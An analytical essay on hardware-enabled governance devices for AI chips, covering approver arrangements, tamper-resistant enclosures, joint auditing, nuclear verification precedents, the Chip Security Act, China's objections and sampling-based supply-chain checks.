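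The most serious civil-liberties objection to requiring several approvers is that, while it protects governments from each other, it does little to protect citizens from them. Rival states might easily agree to block models that help people evade censorship or organize protests. Aarne and Petrie expect a rule with unanimous support to reflect a real consensus about risk, but governments can also agree because they share other interests. A single government could also require its own license for each chip on its territory, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge would give it considerably more power over individual users.

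Among the proposed safeguards, only the baseline of guaranteed computing would directly protect a user against all the approvers acting together. Aarne and Petrie consider it very hard to build into early versions, though they think engineers could perhaps add it later. Users might then live under enforced rules for years before they had the baseline, and the approvers would have to agree to give up some of their power to add it.

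Restricting the system to specialized chips gives people limited protection. Many people use AI through data centers, so a rule about which models may run there would affect them even if their own computers were unrestricted. The system could also be extended to consumer chips later. Aarne and Petrie considered fitting some version of the device to powerful consumer chips and decided that the costs would probably outweigh the benefits, but a future government might weigh them differently. Aarne and Petrie also mention a small tax on general-purpose features or fast networking, to encourage makers of consumer AI chips to sell more limited products, as makers of game consoles already do.

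An owner's right to refuse verification also depends on the country's laws. Where the government can make any demand legal and punish refusal, the owner has no real choice. Still, verification gives a government much less new power than enforced rules would.

Aarne and Petrie's general reply is that states will build such a system only if they become convinced that AI is about as dangerous as nuclear technology. They would then impose some kind of oversight anyway, and flexHEGs could make it more private and more accountable to other countries. This is a fair comparison if the alternative really is intrusive inspection by a single government. It is less persuasive about what happens afterward, because a system that governments built in an emergency would remain after the emergency passed, and they could easily use it for something else.

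Companies would have more practical complaints. Under forced updates, a data center that cost billions of dollars could stop working because governments failed to agree on a document by a deadline. A faulty update could disable many companies' chips at once. Large training runs can last for months, so a new limit could block a run that was legal when it started. The approvers could exempt runs already under way, but developers would then have a reason to start as many large runs as possible whenever they expected the limit to fall.

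## Building a device that rival states can both trust

An agreement about who signs the rules does little good if the chips don't enforce them. Each bloc has to believe that its rival can neither defeat the device nor secretly use it against them. A hidden flaw might leak a bloc's secrets or shut down its chips in a crisis. Petrie and Aarne add that it might introduce small errors that slow down research without anyone noticing. These two worries call for different hardware, because building the device deep into the AI chip makes it harder to defeat but also harder for foreign inspectors to check.

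### Hardware options, from quickest to strongest

Petrie and Aarne do not price the individual options, but they guess that operators would tolerate extra data-center costs of 1–2% in normal circumstances, 5% if regulators require the device, and 20% if it has high-level support. On a $10 billion data center, 5% is $500 million.

| Option | Main strength | Main weakness | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
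| New firmware on existing chips | Needs no new hardware | Only as tamper-resistant as the chip already is | 2–4 years |
| Guarantee processor on the network card | Can see and block traffic between racks | Does not see traffic within a rack | 2–4 years |
| Separate plug-in processor | Easy for outsiders to audit | Easier to deceive or disconnect | 2–4 years |
| Device built into the AI chip | Hard to remove or deceive | Hard to audit, and needs new chips | 3.7–7.9 years |

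AI chips already contain small general-purpose processors that manage the rest of the chip. Nvidia's reportedly have 10 to 40 each, and some of these can access everything on the chip, including its memory. New firmware could turn them into a basic guarantee processor, whose signals would be hard to tamper with because they never leave the chip. But a chip accepts only firmware that its maker has signed, so this would require the maker's help. The chip's design is also secret, so a foreign auditor would struggle to confirm that the firmware does what its source code suggests.

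The network card connects AI chips to the rest of the data center. A guarantee processor on it could read, encrypt or block everything that passes through. Petrie and Aarne think it is the most promising component for outside engineers to modify, because data-center operators can already replace it with another maker's version, as Amazon does. Auditors would only need to watch what goes in and out of the AI chip, without having to trust the inside of it.

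However, the 72 chips in Nvidia's NVL72 racks exchange data over direct links that bypass the card, so it could miss a large amount of joint work. The card could also try to read the chips' memory, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might be able to falsify those readings.

A device closer to the chip could monitor more, but it would have to handle much more data. An Nvidia H100 exchanges up to 128 GB per second with the wider network, 900 GB per second with neighboring chips, and about 3,000 GB per second with its own memory. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting these flows would take hardware equivalent to about 0.5%, 3% and 11% of the chip's computing power, respectively. Dedicated circuits might reduce this overhead.

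Engineers could install a separate guarantee processor in a spare server slot or in place of the server's management module. It could be small and simple, and its designers could publish everything about it without disclosing Nvidia's secrets. It would need a reliable clock, a source of random numbers, storage for months of logs, and ideally signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing it would take 10 to 40 person-years. Because the AI chip can work without this processor, an attacker might disconnect it or feed it false data, so its security depends heavily on the enclosure.

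The strongest option, full integration, puts the guarantee processor on the same piece of silicon as the AI chip. One manufacturing step would make both, so nobody could divert chips from the production line before the device was added. Attackers would probably need specialized laboratory equipment to tamper with the device. Petrie and Aarne suggest confining it to its own block of the chip and publishing that block's design to keep the device open to inspection.

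They expect integration into all the leading chip designs to take 1–4 years. Older chips would then take another 2.7–3.9 years to stop mattering for frontier development. If manufacturers started in October 2026, this would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. It would take longer if the stock of AI chips grew more slowly, since old chips would stay important for longer. The 2–4 year estimate for the other options is more optimistic because it assumes that integration is easy and ends when deployment becomes possible, not when most chips have the device. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027.

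They propose that a third party could develop a version based on the network card for $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its parts (a tamper-evident enclosure, the guarantee processor, a way to log computations, and automatic checks of the logs) total roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining the parts or testing their security. The cost is low by the AI industry's standards, and the money is probably easier to get than cooperation from chipmakers and data-center operators.

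Commercial confidential computing, the technology behind the private evaluations described earlier, is a weaker alternative already on the market. It can sign records of a training run but cannot stop anyone from running other software. In 2025, academic researchers showed that attackers with physical access to a server could defeat several of these commercial protections. A government has physical access to every server on its territory, so Petrie and Aarne would use confidential computing between states only as a stopgap, backed by seals, extra sensors and intelligence agencies.

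### The enclosure

The device needs a secure enclosure because attackers may have physical access to it. A tamper-evident enclosure, which only shows that someone has opened it, could use seals and round-the-clock cameras, as nuclear inspectors do. Petrie and Aarne think a version for AI chips would take 2–10 person-years and could be ready within 1–3 years. Attackers have reportedly defeated some Cold War seals, though this would be harder across a whole data center.

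A tamper-responsive enclosure detects tampering and responds automatically. Its sensors can monitor the electrical properties of a fine conducting mesh in the walls, along with temperature and radiation, and a battery keeps them running when the power is off. Besides erasing its secrets, the device could destroy the chip by discharging capacitors through it or igniting a thin layer of reactive material on its surface. Engineers could add capacitors to existing chips, whereas the microscopic fuses mentioned earlier have to be part of the chip's design. The sensors would have to be very reliable, because a false alarm would ruin a working chip.

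A physically unclonable function can derive the device's secret key from tiny irregularities in its enclosure. Cutting into the enclosure changes these irregularities and destroys the key. This needs no battery, but the device may take seconds to compute the key, which is too slow to stop some attacks. Losing the key stops the chip from signing, but not from computing. Designers could encrypt the chip's firmware with the key so that losing the key also disables the chip, but one leak of the decrypted firmware might let a state revive all its chips.

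Heat makes it hard to fit such an enclosure to an AI chip, which can give off up to 1,200 watts. If the enclosure passes between the chip and its cooler, it must be very thin and conduct heat well. If it surrounds the cooler too, it must let air or liquid through without letting tools in. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal foam that blocks any direct path to the chip, or sealing a loop of coolant inside and transferring its heat through the enclosure's wall.

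Repairs are another difficulty, because a technician who could open an enclosure for repairs could also tamper with what was inside. Hardware problems are common in large training runs. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,000 chips, and traced 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware. With one chip per enclosure, the operator could replace the whole unit instead of opening it. An enclosure around a full rack would be quicker to design, because it would not have to fit around a particular chip, but it would need spare chips inside, and one successful break-in would expose dozens of chips.

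It is also unclear how well any enclosure would resist a state. Petrie and Aarne think national governments can likely defeat the best current ones, but they find the cost per device hard to estimate. In the earlier example, one bloc may have hidden 40,000 chips. Defeating the enclosures at $1,000 per chip would cost $40 million, a small sum for a government. At $1 million per chip, the total would be $40 billion, and the bloc would probably do better to build ordinary chips in secret. Even an expensive attack would be worthwhile for stealing a powerful model, though, because that may require opening only one device.

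Makers of existing enclosures publish little about how they work, probably because secrecy is part of the protection. Rival states could not rely on secrecy, because each would insist on knowing exactly what surrounds its chips. The enclosure would therefore have to resist engineers who had studied its design and perhaps contributed to it.

### Auditing, joint design and redundant parts

States could get a design they both accept by auditing an existing one, designing a new one together, or having each side supply its own version of the critical parts.

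Auditing existing designs would be the quickest option. Aarne and Petrie have little confidence in ordinary commercial security features, which companies develop in a hurry for customers who cannot judge them, and which are often tightly integrated with the rest of a proprietary chip. They are more hopeful about open projects. OpenTitan and Caliptra are published designs for small security processors that can check a chip's firmware when it starts. seL4 is an operating system kernel with a mathematical proof that its code matches its specification. These projects have limited resources, which governments could easily increase.

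Even a completely public design can contain a hidden weakness. Dual_EC_DRBG was a US standard for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. It contained fixed constants, and cryptographers pointed out that whoever chose them could have kept a matching secret that made the output predictable. People have long speculated that the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence agency, deliberately weakened the standard. Reading the published standard could not show whether anyone held the secret. A rival reviewing a finished flexHEG design might face the same problem with any choice the designers could have made differently.

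In a joint design, each side can question the other's proposals, and the group can settle on options that nobody objects to. For example, the two sides could choose constants by a procedure that both take part in, so that neither holds a matching secret. Joint design is slower, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could still use its place in the project to argue for an enclosure or a circuit with a subtle weakness that it already knows how to exploit.

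If the blocs can't work together even this much, each could supply a guarantee processor built to the same specification. The device would lock unless the two processors' outputs matched. A backdoor in bloc B's processor therefore could not forge a receipt, because bloc A's processor would not produce the same one. Other countries could trust the device too, if they didn't expect A and B to collude. Aarne and Petrie think this redundancy might raise the overhead from, say, 5% of a chip's cost to 10%.

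A processor that can lock the device by giving a wrong answer is also a hidden off switch. Petrie and Aarne mention using three processors and following the majority. No single supplier could then forge a receipt or stop the chip, but any two could. Two rival blocs would also have to find a third supplier that both accept. Random numbers would probably be a problem too, because processors that choose them independently won't produce matching encrypted output. The processors would need a shared source of randomness that both blocs trust.

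The circuit that compares the outputs needs protection too. Aarne and Petrie suggest nested enclosures made by different blocs. Alternatively, A could make the enclosures for B's chips while B makes them for A's. Each side would then want its enclosures to be as hard to break as possible, and a backdoor would be of little use to a maker without physical access to the chips. This swap wouldn't work for the guarantee processor, because A could hide a flaw in it that let A restrict B's chips remotely.

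Software and the processor's logical design are the best candidates for auditing because reviewers can examine them line by line and sometimes prove mathematically that they are correct. Someone still has to check that the factory made the chip the reviewers approved. Aarne and Petrie recommend a new joint design for the enclosure, since nobody can prove a physical barrier correct in the same way and existing ones may not be good enough. I would add redundant processors only if the audit failed to satisfy one side, because they add cost and a new way to shut chips down.

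### The nuclear precedent

Governments have tried to build a device like this before. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, began the Trilateral Initiative. The two states wanted the agency to confirm that plutonium left over from their weapons programs stayed out of weapons. But the material's form and composition were secret, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers from helping others build a bomb. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the participants first looked for an instrument that could not pick up secrets. When they found none, they decided to put ordinary instruments behind an "information barrier" that let out only a pass or a fail.

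The device would check whether a sealed container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade (less than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239), and whether there was more of it than an agreed amount. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the information barrier as protecting both sides by keeping the inspector away from the data and the host away from the equipment.

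The participants also had to settle who would supply the equipment. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) explains that if the IAEA provided it, the two states would test it using undisclosed methods. They might reject it without giving a reason, or never return it. If they accepted it, the IAEA would have to check that they had not altered it during the tests. The three parties eventually agreed to design, manufacture, test and authenticate the equipment together, which is essentially the joint approach that Aarne and Petrie recommend for the enclosure.

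The finished device was harder to check than ordinary equipment. An inspector would normally test an instrument on a sample with known contents, but the contents of the real items were secret. The engineers therefore gave the device two modes. In open mode it measured unclassified plutonium and displayed all the data, so the inspector could see that it worked. In secure mode it showed only the pass or fail results, and any intrusion cut the power and wiped the data. The inspector could trust the secure mode only if the device behaved the same way in both, so the engineers gave the measuring equipment no information about which mode was in use.

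A verifier could test a guarantee processor in a similar way, by giving it a training job whose computation both sides already know and checking the receipt. The processor must not be able to detect the test. Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen's cars, which were modified to pass emissions tests they should have failed, as an example of the kind of deception a flexHEG must withstand.

American engineers built two prototypes and demonstrated them in 1999 and 2000. Langner and colleagues report that some faults appeared only in secure mode, where the engineers had no diagnostic information and lost a lot of time looking for the causes. They suggested showing error codes to the host alone, through a one-way connection to reassure the inspector that the host could not use it to tamper. Operators of flexHEG chips would probably have the same problem on a much larger scale, since they would have to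 diagnose failures in thousands of devices they are not allowed to open.

By November 2001 the United States and Russia were close to a model legal agreement, but the new administrations of George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin were less supportive, and the initiative ended in 2002. According to its final report, the working group had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. But according to Mayhew, the participants were still debating how to authenticate the equipment, had only an unofficial cost estimate of $10 million a year, and had not agreed on what would make the removal of plutonium irreversible. The final report is persuasive that the measurements were possible, but it does not show that either side had settled on a way to trust the machine.

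### The test at Sarov

The laboratories carried on without the IAEA. The United States paid for a finished device, called AVNG, and the Russian nuclear laboratory at Sarov built it, as Smith records in the annotated bibliography *AVNG*. One of the device's two computers checked the type of container and controlled the mode, and the other took the measurements. Data could travel only from the measuring computer to the control computer, so the measuring computer could not receive information about whether an item was secret.

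In June 2009 the Russians demonstrated the AVNG over three days, as Kondratov, Livke and colleagues describe in *AVNG System Demonstration*. The device was in a secure area that the American observers could not enter, so they followed by telephone from a conference room and watched video of the demonstration each afternoon. To confirm that the video was genuine, they gave the Russians unpredictable objects to show on camera, such as an airline baggage tag, and asked the operators by telephone to smile and wave. They also chose which plutonium source the operators would measure next.

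Grooves on the containers signaled to the device that the contents were unclassified. For one measurement, the operators filled in a groove so the device would treat a known source as classified. They also opened a door while the device was in secure mode, cut the power, and pressed the emergency stop. Every result was correct, and the device shut itself down when it was supposed to.

The test succeeded, but it was fairly easy. The Russians had made four plutonium sources, one of them almost exactly at the thresholds, with 2 kg of plutonium and an isotope ratio of 0.10. Kondratov and colleagues describe measurements of only the other three, which were well above or below each threshold. Nobody was trying to cheat either, so the test showed that the device worked as designed, but not that it would have exposed a host who had secretly changed it.

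Thron, MacArthur and colleagues write in *AVNG Authentication Features* that authentication generally cannot give absolute confidence and has to rely on many layers. The American observers were confident largely because they had discussed the design and the choice of parts with the Russians for years. They knew what each component was for and what should happen at each step. The IAEA took part in the early design but not the 2009 demonstration, and Mayhew notes that it would still have had to authenticate the device for itself.

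### Two copies of one design

In 2007 Britain and Norway began developing a simpler version, an information barrier that a nuclear state and a non-nuclear state could both trust. According to a UK government account of its arms control research, they designed and tested it with cobalt-60, a radioactive material that reveals nothing about warheads. Both teams could therefore discuss every technical problem freely. Hoibraten (2011) describes the result as a portable, battery-powered device made from cheap commercial parts. In 2009 each country built its own prototype from the agreed design, and a second joint system followed in 2010.

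Rival blocs could similarly agree on a single public design for a guarantee processor, each build it independently, and compare the copies. They could also develop it on harmless workloads, so that neither side's engineers would have to see a real frontier model. The British and Norwegian teams were allies, though, and their device did not have to withstand a determined attempt to subvert it.

Their project also left open how much a device can hide before its answers stop being useful. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) points out that questions must be broad to protect secrets, but a broad question is easier to satisfy with a fake warhead. A flaw in the barrier could also leak secrets to the inspectors or let a fake pass. FlexHEG receipts involve the same trade-off. "Less than 10²⁶ FLOP" discloses less than an exact total, but it also gives a verifier less to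 compare with other evidence. Researchers are still working on the nuclear version. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) present a proof of concept that is built from separate analog components and observes only the few signals it needs.

The nuclear engineers won trust partly by giving up flexibility. In the Trilateral design, the software was as small as possible, was stored in memory that nobody could rewrite, and did only its task. A guarantee processor, by contrast, would run software that the approvers could replace, perhaps every month at first, and each bloc would have to review every new version before trusting it. American, Russian and IAEA experts began work in December 1997, and nobody demonstrated the AVNG until more than eleven years later, although the end of the initiative in 2002 presumably caused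 some of the delay.

Designers could make the reviews more manageable by dividing the device in two. A small core that never changes could hold the keys, check signatures and control the tamper response, while a replaceable part holds the rules. Each bloc could examine the core once, over several years if necessary, and then review only the changes to the rules. But any flaw the blocs missed in the core would stay in every chip until someone replaced the hardware.

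## Moving from one country's chip controls to a shared system

Rival governments may not commission a jointly reviewed flexHEG until they urgently need an agreement. Petrie and colleagues therefore sketch a path in which demand for other uses would fund the technology first. Companies would want it to protect their models, and the United States would want it to enforce its chip export controls. By the time rivals needed to verify a treaty, much of the equipment would already be in place.

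### The expected path

The path to a shared system starts with commercial demand for security. AI companies want to protect their models from theft, so chipmakers already sell confidential computing. Petrie and colleagues expected Nvidia to extend it to jobs that run on many chips, and Amazon to encrypt all traffic between its servers with custom network cards. They imagined that this demand and US export rules might together produce a standard design, probably the version based on the network card, with only basic physical protection at first.

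Governments would then make the design compulsory in some places. The United States could require it in foreign data centers that want advanced American chips or models, and could add it to the security standards for cloud services that federal agencies buy. Buyers in countries that the United States does not fully trust would have a reason to accept the design, because it would let them buy chips they would otherwise be denied. Years of ordinary use would expose the design's worst flaws.

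The international stage would begin when major governments decided to restrain AI development, perhaps after a serious accident. They would install the existing equipment in the data centers of the leading laboratories, and then in others where a laboratory might hide a side project. Engineers from each side would review the design documents and source code together, question every choice, and take some devices apart to check that they matched the documents. Meanwhile, an international body would oversee chip factories and start work on replacement equipment that all sides had approved.

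On this path, rivals start to examine the device only after governments have come to depend on it. Petrie and colleagues admit the early system would not be entirely trustworthy, but they hope earlier testing would make it good enough as a stopgap.

### From the AI Diffusion Framework to the Chip Security Act

The path relied on the AI Diffusion Framework, export rules that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rules sorted countries into tiers, and the second tier covered most of the world: countries that were neither close American allies nor under a US arms embargo. Approved companies could build large data centers there, but from 2026 those that ran export-controlled models would have had to keep the weights behind a narrow interface that even a rogue employee could not bypass. Petrie and colleagues suggested adding location checks and tamper responses to these requirements.

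The framework never came into force. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rules and told its officials not to enforce them. The path lost its most detailed legal basis about a month after Petrie and colleagues published it.

In the same month, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which has a narrower aim. Smugglers were shipping American chips to China through third countries, and the *Financial Times* found that $1 billion worth had arrived in three months (cited in Transformer, *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips (Office of Representative Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). A House committee approved a revised version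 42 to 0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*).

A scandal then helped the bill more than any convergence of security needs did. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer under US investigation for alleged chip smuggling. US officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Beijing has called this suspicion unfounded. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the affair strengthened a bipartisan push to attach chip controls to the annual defense bill.

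In early December, the last committee chairman whose approval the bill needed agreed to include it in an annual legislative package with minimal changes, according to Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg. Congress still had to release and pass the package, as it has every year for half a century. The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales to China of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

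*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered for the defense bill in June 2026, would accept several kinds of "chip security mechanism". An exporter's options would include location checks, regular on-site inventories, and written statements from a trusted company that it still controls the chips. The text does not direct the Commerce Department to require kill switches, limits on where a chip will run, or any change to the hardware, so it would not itself mandate flexHEGs. Its requirements don't apply to chips inside the United States, and the first rule could demand only techniques that were already feasible when the law passed.

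Under a later provision, the department would have to assess ways to prevent tampering each year for several years, and could then require stronger hardware mechanisms. If Congress passed this text at the end of 2026, the first rule would be due at the end of 2027 and the first of these assessments a year later. The department would then have up to two more years to require anything stronger, so a stronger requirement could come as late as the end of 2030.

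### Fleet Intelligence and the industry's objections

The chip industry opposed compulsory tracking from the start. In July 2025 trade groups, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, asked Congress to reconsider the "burdensome" requirements and review their feasibility first. In March 2026 the association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable.

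Published cost estimates make the feasibility complaint look weak, at least for location checks. Transformer cites research from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggesting that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and take as little as six months. The system would also need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. Researchers have already demonstrated such a check on Nvidia's H100. James Petrie, who co-wrote the flexHEG reports, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows that its processors already contain the necessary key. (He works for the Future of Life Institute, which funds flexHEG research and also donates to Transformer's publisher.)

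Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him they could comply but never put this in writing. Infobae, retelling his interview with *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Nvidia did not confirm his account.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software supports Foster's argument. Introduced in December 2025, it lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers and can show which country a chip is in. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang testified to a Senate committee, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use the tool so that the Commerce Department could audit which chips they had and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-center chips. That is a small part of the market. According to Lau and colleagues, by May the department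 had approved sales of nearly 880,000 American chips to Chinese buyers alone, though none had shipped yet.

Fleet Intelligence tests the early stages of Petrie and colleagues' path, because an export-control problem has made this commercial monitoring product a condition of sale for some customers. It reports the chips' location and identity but does not show which models they trained, and the requirement does not involve a secure enclosure.

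The industry's commercial objection is stronger. Foreign buyers may distrust tracked chips and turn to Huawei or other suppliers, although Transformer notes that these remain far behind in quality and scale. If enough buyers left, the United States would be unable to track the chips it wanted to monitor, and a shared system would have to cover more chipmakers.

Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would require licenses for advanced processors, and each chip would have to verify its license before going online. He thinks the current bill falls short because it would help officials find a diverted chip but not stop it from working. His proposal resembles the operating licenses described earlier, except that the US government would presumably be the only issuer. If it covered exports, Washington could stop a foreign customer's chips by declining to renew their licenses, and the customer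 would not have the protection of a second required signature.

### How China read the proposals

Chinese officials objected to tracking and shut-off features before any US law required them. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market, and to submit supporting documents. *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the official account in China Daily, mentions US lawmakers' calls for tracking on exported chips. According to the translation in Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025), the regulator also said that American experts had revealed "mature tracking and location and remote shutdown technologies" in Nvidia's chips. It named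 none of these experts and published no findings of its own about the H20.

Nvidia immediately denied the claim, telling the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors for remote control (Fortune, 2025). It then argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that such features would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. Nvidia cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption device with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found serious flaws. It distinguished built-in controls from optional software that customers use with their knowledge and consent.

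Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some chip shipments. Although the trackers were not built into the chips, Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, treated them as part of the same pattern. Its commentary warned that customers would look elsewhere if they saw American chips as "Trojan horses for surveillance", according to a Reuters summary in Daily Sabah, *China calls US 'surveillance empire' over chip shipment trackers* (2025). When the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centers in November 2026, China's Foreign Ministry called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*.

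These statements are weak evidence of what Chinese engineers believe, because Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security scare about American ones helps with that whether or not the danger is real. Still, an official who opposes a deal could use the same arguments against a flexHEG. Nvidia has also weakened its reply to these arguments. In August 2025 it defended software that customers chose to use, but sixteen months after the summons it made such software compulsory for some customers, with the results used in US audits.

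### Whether national tracking prepares the way

Petrie and colleagues' optimistic view has some support. A national system would give engineers practice in identifying chips remotely and in telling a faulty chip from a stolen one. Under Huizenga's text, the Commerce Department could require companies to report failed checks and signs of tampering, and its yearly assessments would estimate the cost of defeating the mechanisms at scale. Designers of an agreement need that estimate, which Petrie and Aarne found hard to make for secure enclosures. But the assessments could include classified annexes, so a rival might never see the most useful figures.

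It is harder to argue that this stage would build familiarity with the system, because the countries that gained it would not be the ones that need it most. The Chip Security Act would monitor chips in third countries to keep them out of China, so Chinese engineers would learn about the system mainly as its target. The United States would finish this stage with a working tool, but its companies would have no experience of a foreign government verifying their data centers, because chips in the United States are exempt.

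American policy has also been unstable. The government dropped the Diffusion Framework, let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers from December 2025, and tightened the rules again within a year. Nvidia and the White House got a related measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the previous year's defense bill. Foreign states have little reason to invest in a device whose purpose depends on policy that changes this often.

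Unilateral tracking will probably help a few components mature, especially device identity and location checks, but make China more suspicious of any system that contains them. The harm depends largely on whether the United States goes beyond checking where chips are and adds a way to shut them off, such as a license that only Washington can renew. That would confirm the fear that the Chinese regulator expressed in 2025 and make China less likely to trust a later offer to share control.

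### From a national system to a mutual one

The table compares Huizenga's text with what two rival blocs would need.

| | Chip Security Act, June 2026 text | Mutual system |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | AI data-center chips outside the United States that fall under US export controls | New AI chips in both blocs, whoever made them |
| What a check shows | Whether a chip has gone to a forbidden country | Also how owners used the chip, if the agreement limits use |
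| Who checks | The Commerce Department and companies it trusts | Each bloc checks the other |
| Who keeps the register | The Commerce Department | A joint body, or each bloc with a copy |
| Who changes the requirements | The Commerce Department | Approvers from both blocs |

The chipmaker could publish the location-checking software now for foreign engineers to examine, since the method does not depend on secrecy. Reviewing the hardware would be harder. US export controls also cover technical information about advanced chips, so American engineers would need their government's permission to go through a design with Chinese colleagues. The export controls that create demand for the device would therefore obstruct the joint review that Petrie and colleagues plan for later.

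Today the maker alone approves a chip's firmware and vouches for which devices are genuine. A mutual system would need both blocs' approval for new firmware and a list of devices that both had checked. Each bloc would also need its own landmark servers for checking chips' locations, because neither would accept results from servers that only the other controlled. The Clipper Chip is a useful warning because its designers split each decryption key between two US government agencies, which gave foreigners no protection.

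Reciprocal coverage is probably the hardest change politically. Congress would have to let foreign verifiers receive evidence from American data centers, and China would have to fit an equivalent device to chips from Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers. The obvious bargain is that China could buy better chips if they carried a device that both sides trusted. Huizenga's text leaves some room for this by letting the Commerce Department recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms. But it treats countries under a US arms embargo, including China, as places the chips must not reach, and the AI Overwatch Act would forbid the most attractive sales.

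A government that wants to keep a mutual system possible could start with its own chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest that governments use the equipment in their own high-security data centers. The United States could install it at one less sensitive site, publish the software, and invite foreign observers to check the receipts. That would cost little compared with a national tracking system and would show China that American chips are subject to the same checks. It would also be wise to leave out any ability to shut chips down until the other side holds one of the keys.

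## Overseeing production and accounting for chips

Two blocs that share a register of chips need to know that the listed devices left the factory as designed and that neither side has many unlisted chips. Aarne and Petrie sort the possible attacks by where they happen. A state could corrupt the production of guarantee processors, so that some sign false receipts from the start. It could divert sound devices to a secret site and open them there, or tamper with them inside a known data center. It could also avoid flexHEGs by secretly making AI chips without them or by stockpiling older chips.

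The number of compromised chips a cheater needs depends on the goal. Training a large forbidden model takes thousands, while misusing a finished model on a small scale takes only a few. Copying the weights of a model that a rival has shared under controlled deployment may take only one, so a check that is good at finding thousands of compromised chips may have almost no chance of catching this kind of cheating.

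### From the factory to the data center

In a plant that makes guarantee processors for both blocs, Aarne and Petrie would lock the machines to the approved design where feasible, so that making anything else would require permission from the international body running the agreement. Each bloc would keep someone on site, cameras would record the work, and staff would undergo background checks for links to intelligence agencies. Signs that the lock was failing might include unscheduled requests to change the design, or a mismatch between the silicon that enters the plant and the chips that leave it.

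After chipmakers run their usual tests for defects, a separate organization would test every guarantee processor again. A random draw would assign the chips to laboratories, so a state that had corrupted one laboratory could not steer a bad batch to it. Random assignment also means that the laboratories should all reject about the same share of chips. If one keeps rejecting fewer, the blocs should find out why. Both blocs would need to take part in the draw, since anyone who controlled it alone could choose which laboratory received which chips.

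The processors then travel in tamper-evident packaging to the factory that joins them to AI chips and seals them in enclosures. Accidents will sometimes break seals or delay deliveries, so the warning sign is a pattern, such as repeated problems on one route.

About one finished device in 1,000 would go to a laboratory for much harsher tests. Technicians would feed it unusual inputs to look for unexpected behavior, attack the enclosure to see whether the device disables itself, and image the chip in detail to compare it with the approved design. Customers would receive a random mix of the remaining devices, so nobody could buy a whole compromised batch.

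An attacker would have to beat several largely independent layers of this system, which Aarne and Petrie think would be extremely difficult even for a small number of chips. If the attacker had a one-in-four chance of getting past each of three layers, and the layers were fully independent, the chance of getting past all three would be 1 in 64. The chance could be higher if the same officials supervised both a laboratory and the random draw, because one corrupt group could then weaken both at once.

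Aarne and Petrie would publish these procedures because the most likely attackers are the participating states, which would know them anyway. They would also reward authorized teams, including intelligence agencies, for getting a compromised device through the tests. A long run of clean results could mean either that nobody is cheating or that the tests are poor. If the laboratories also miss flaws planted by an authorized team, the tests are poor.

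Full integration would make all of this harder, because foreign officials would have to watch the production of the AI chip itself, which could expose its maker's trade secrets.

### What a random sample can catch

If testers pick each device with probability p, and an attacker has compromised n devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 1 in 1,000 and 1,000 compromised devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 63%. Aarne and Petrie give the right formula and figure in a footnote, but mislabel the formula as the chance that the sample includes no compromised devices, which is (1 − p)ⁿ, or 37%.

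| Compromised devices | Chance of catching at least one when testing 1 in 1,000 | Share to test for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 10 | 1% | 26% |
| 100 | 10% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.03% |

For a 95% chance of sampling at least one chip from a large batch of n chips, the sampling rate must be about 3/n. Negotiators therefore have to decide what the smallest dangerous batch is before they can choose a rate.

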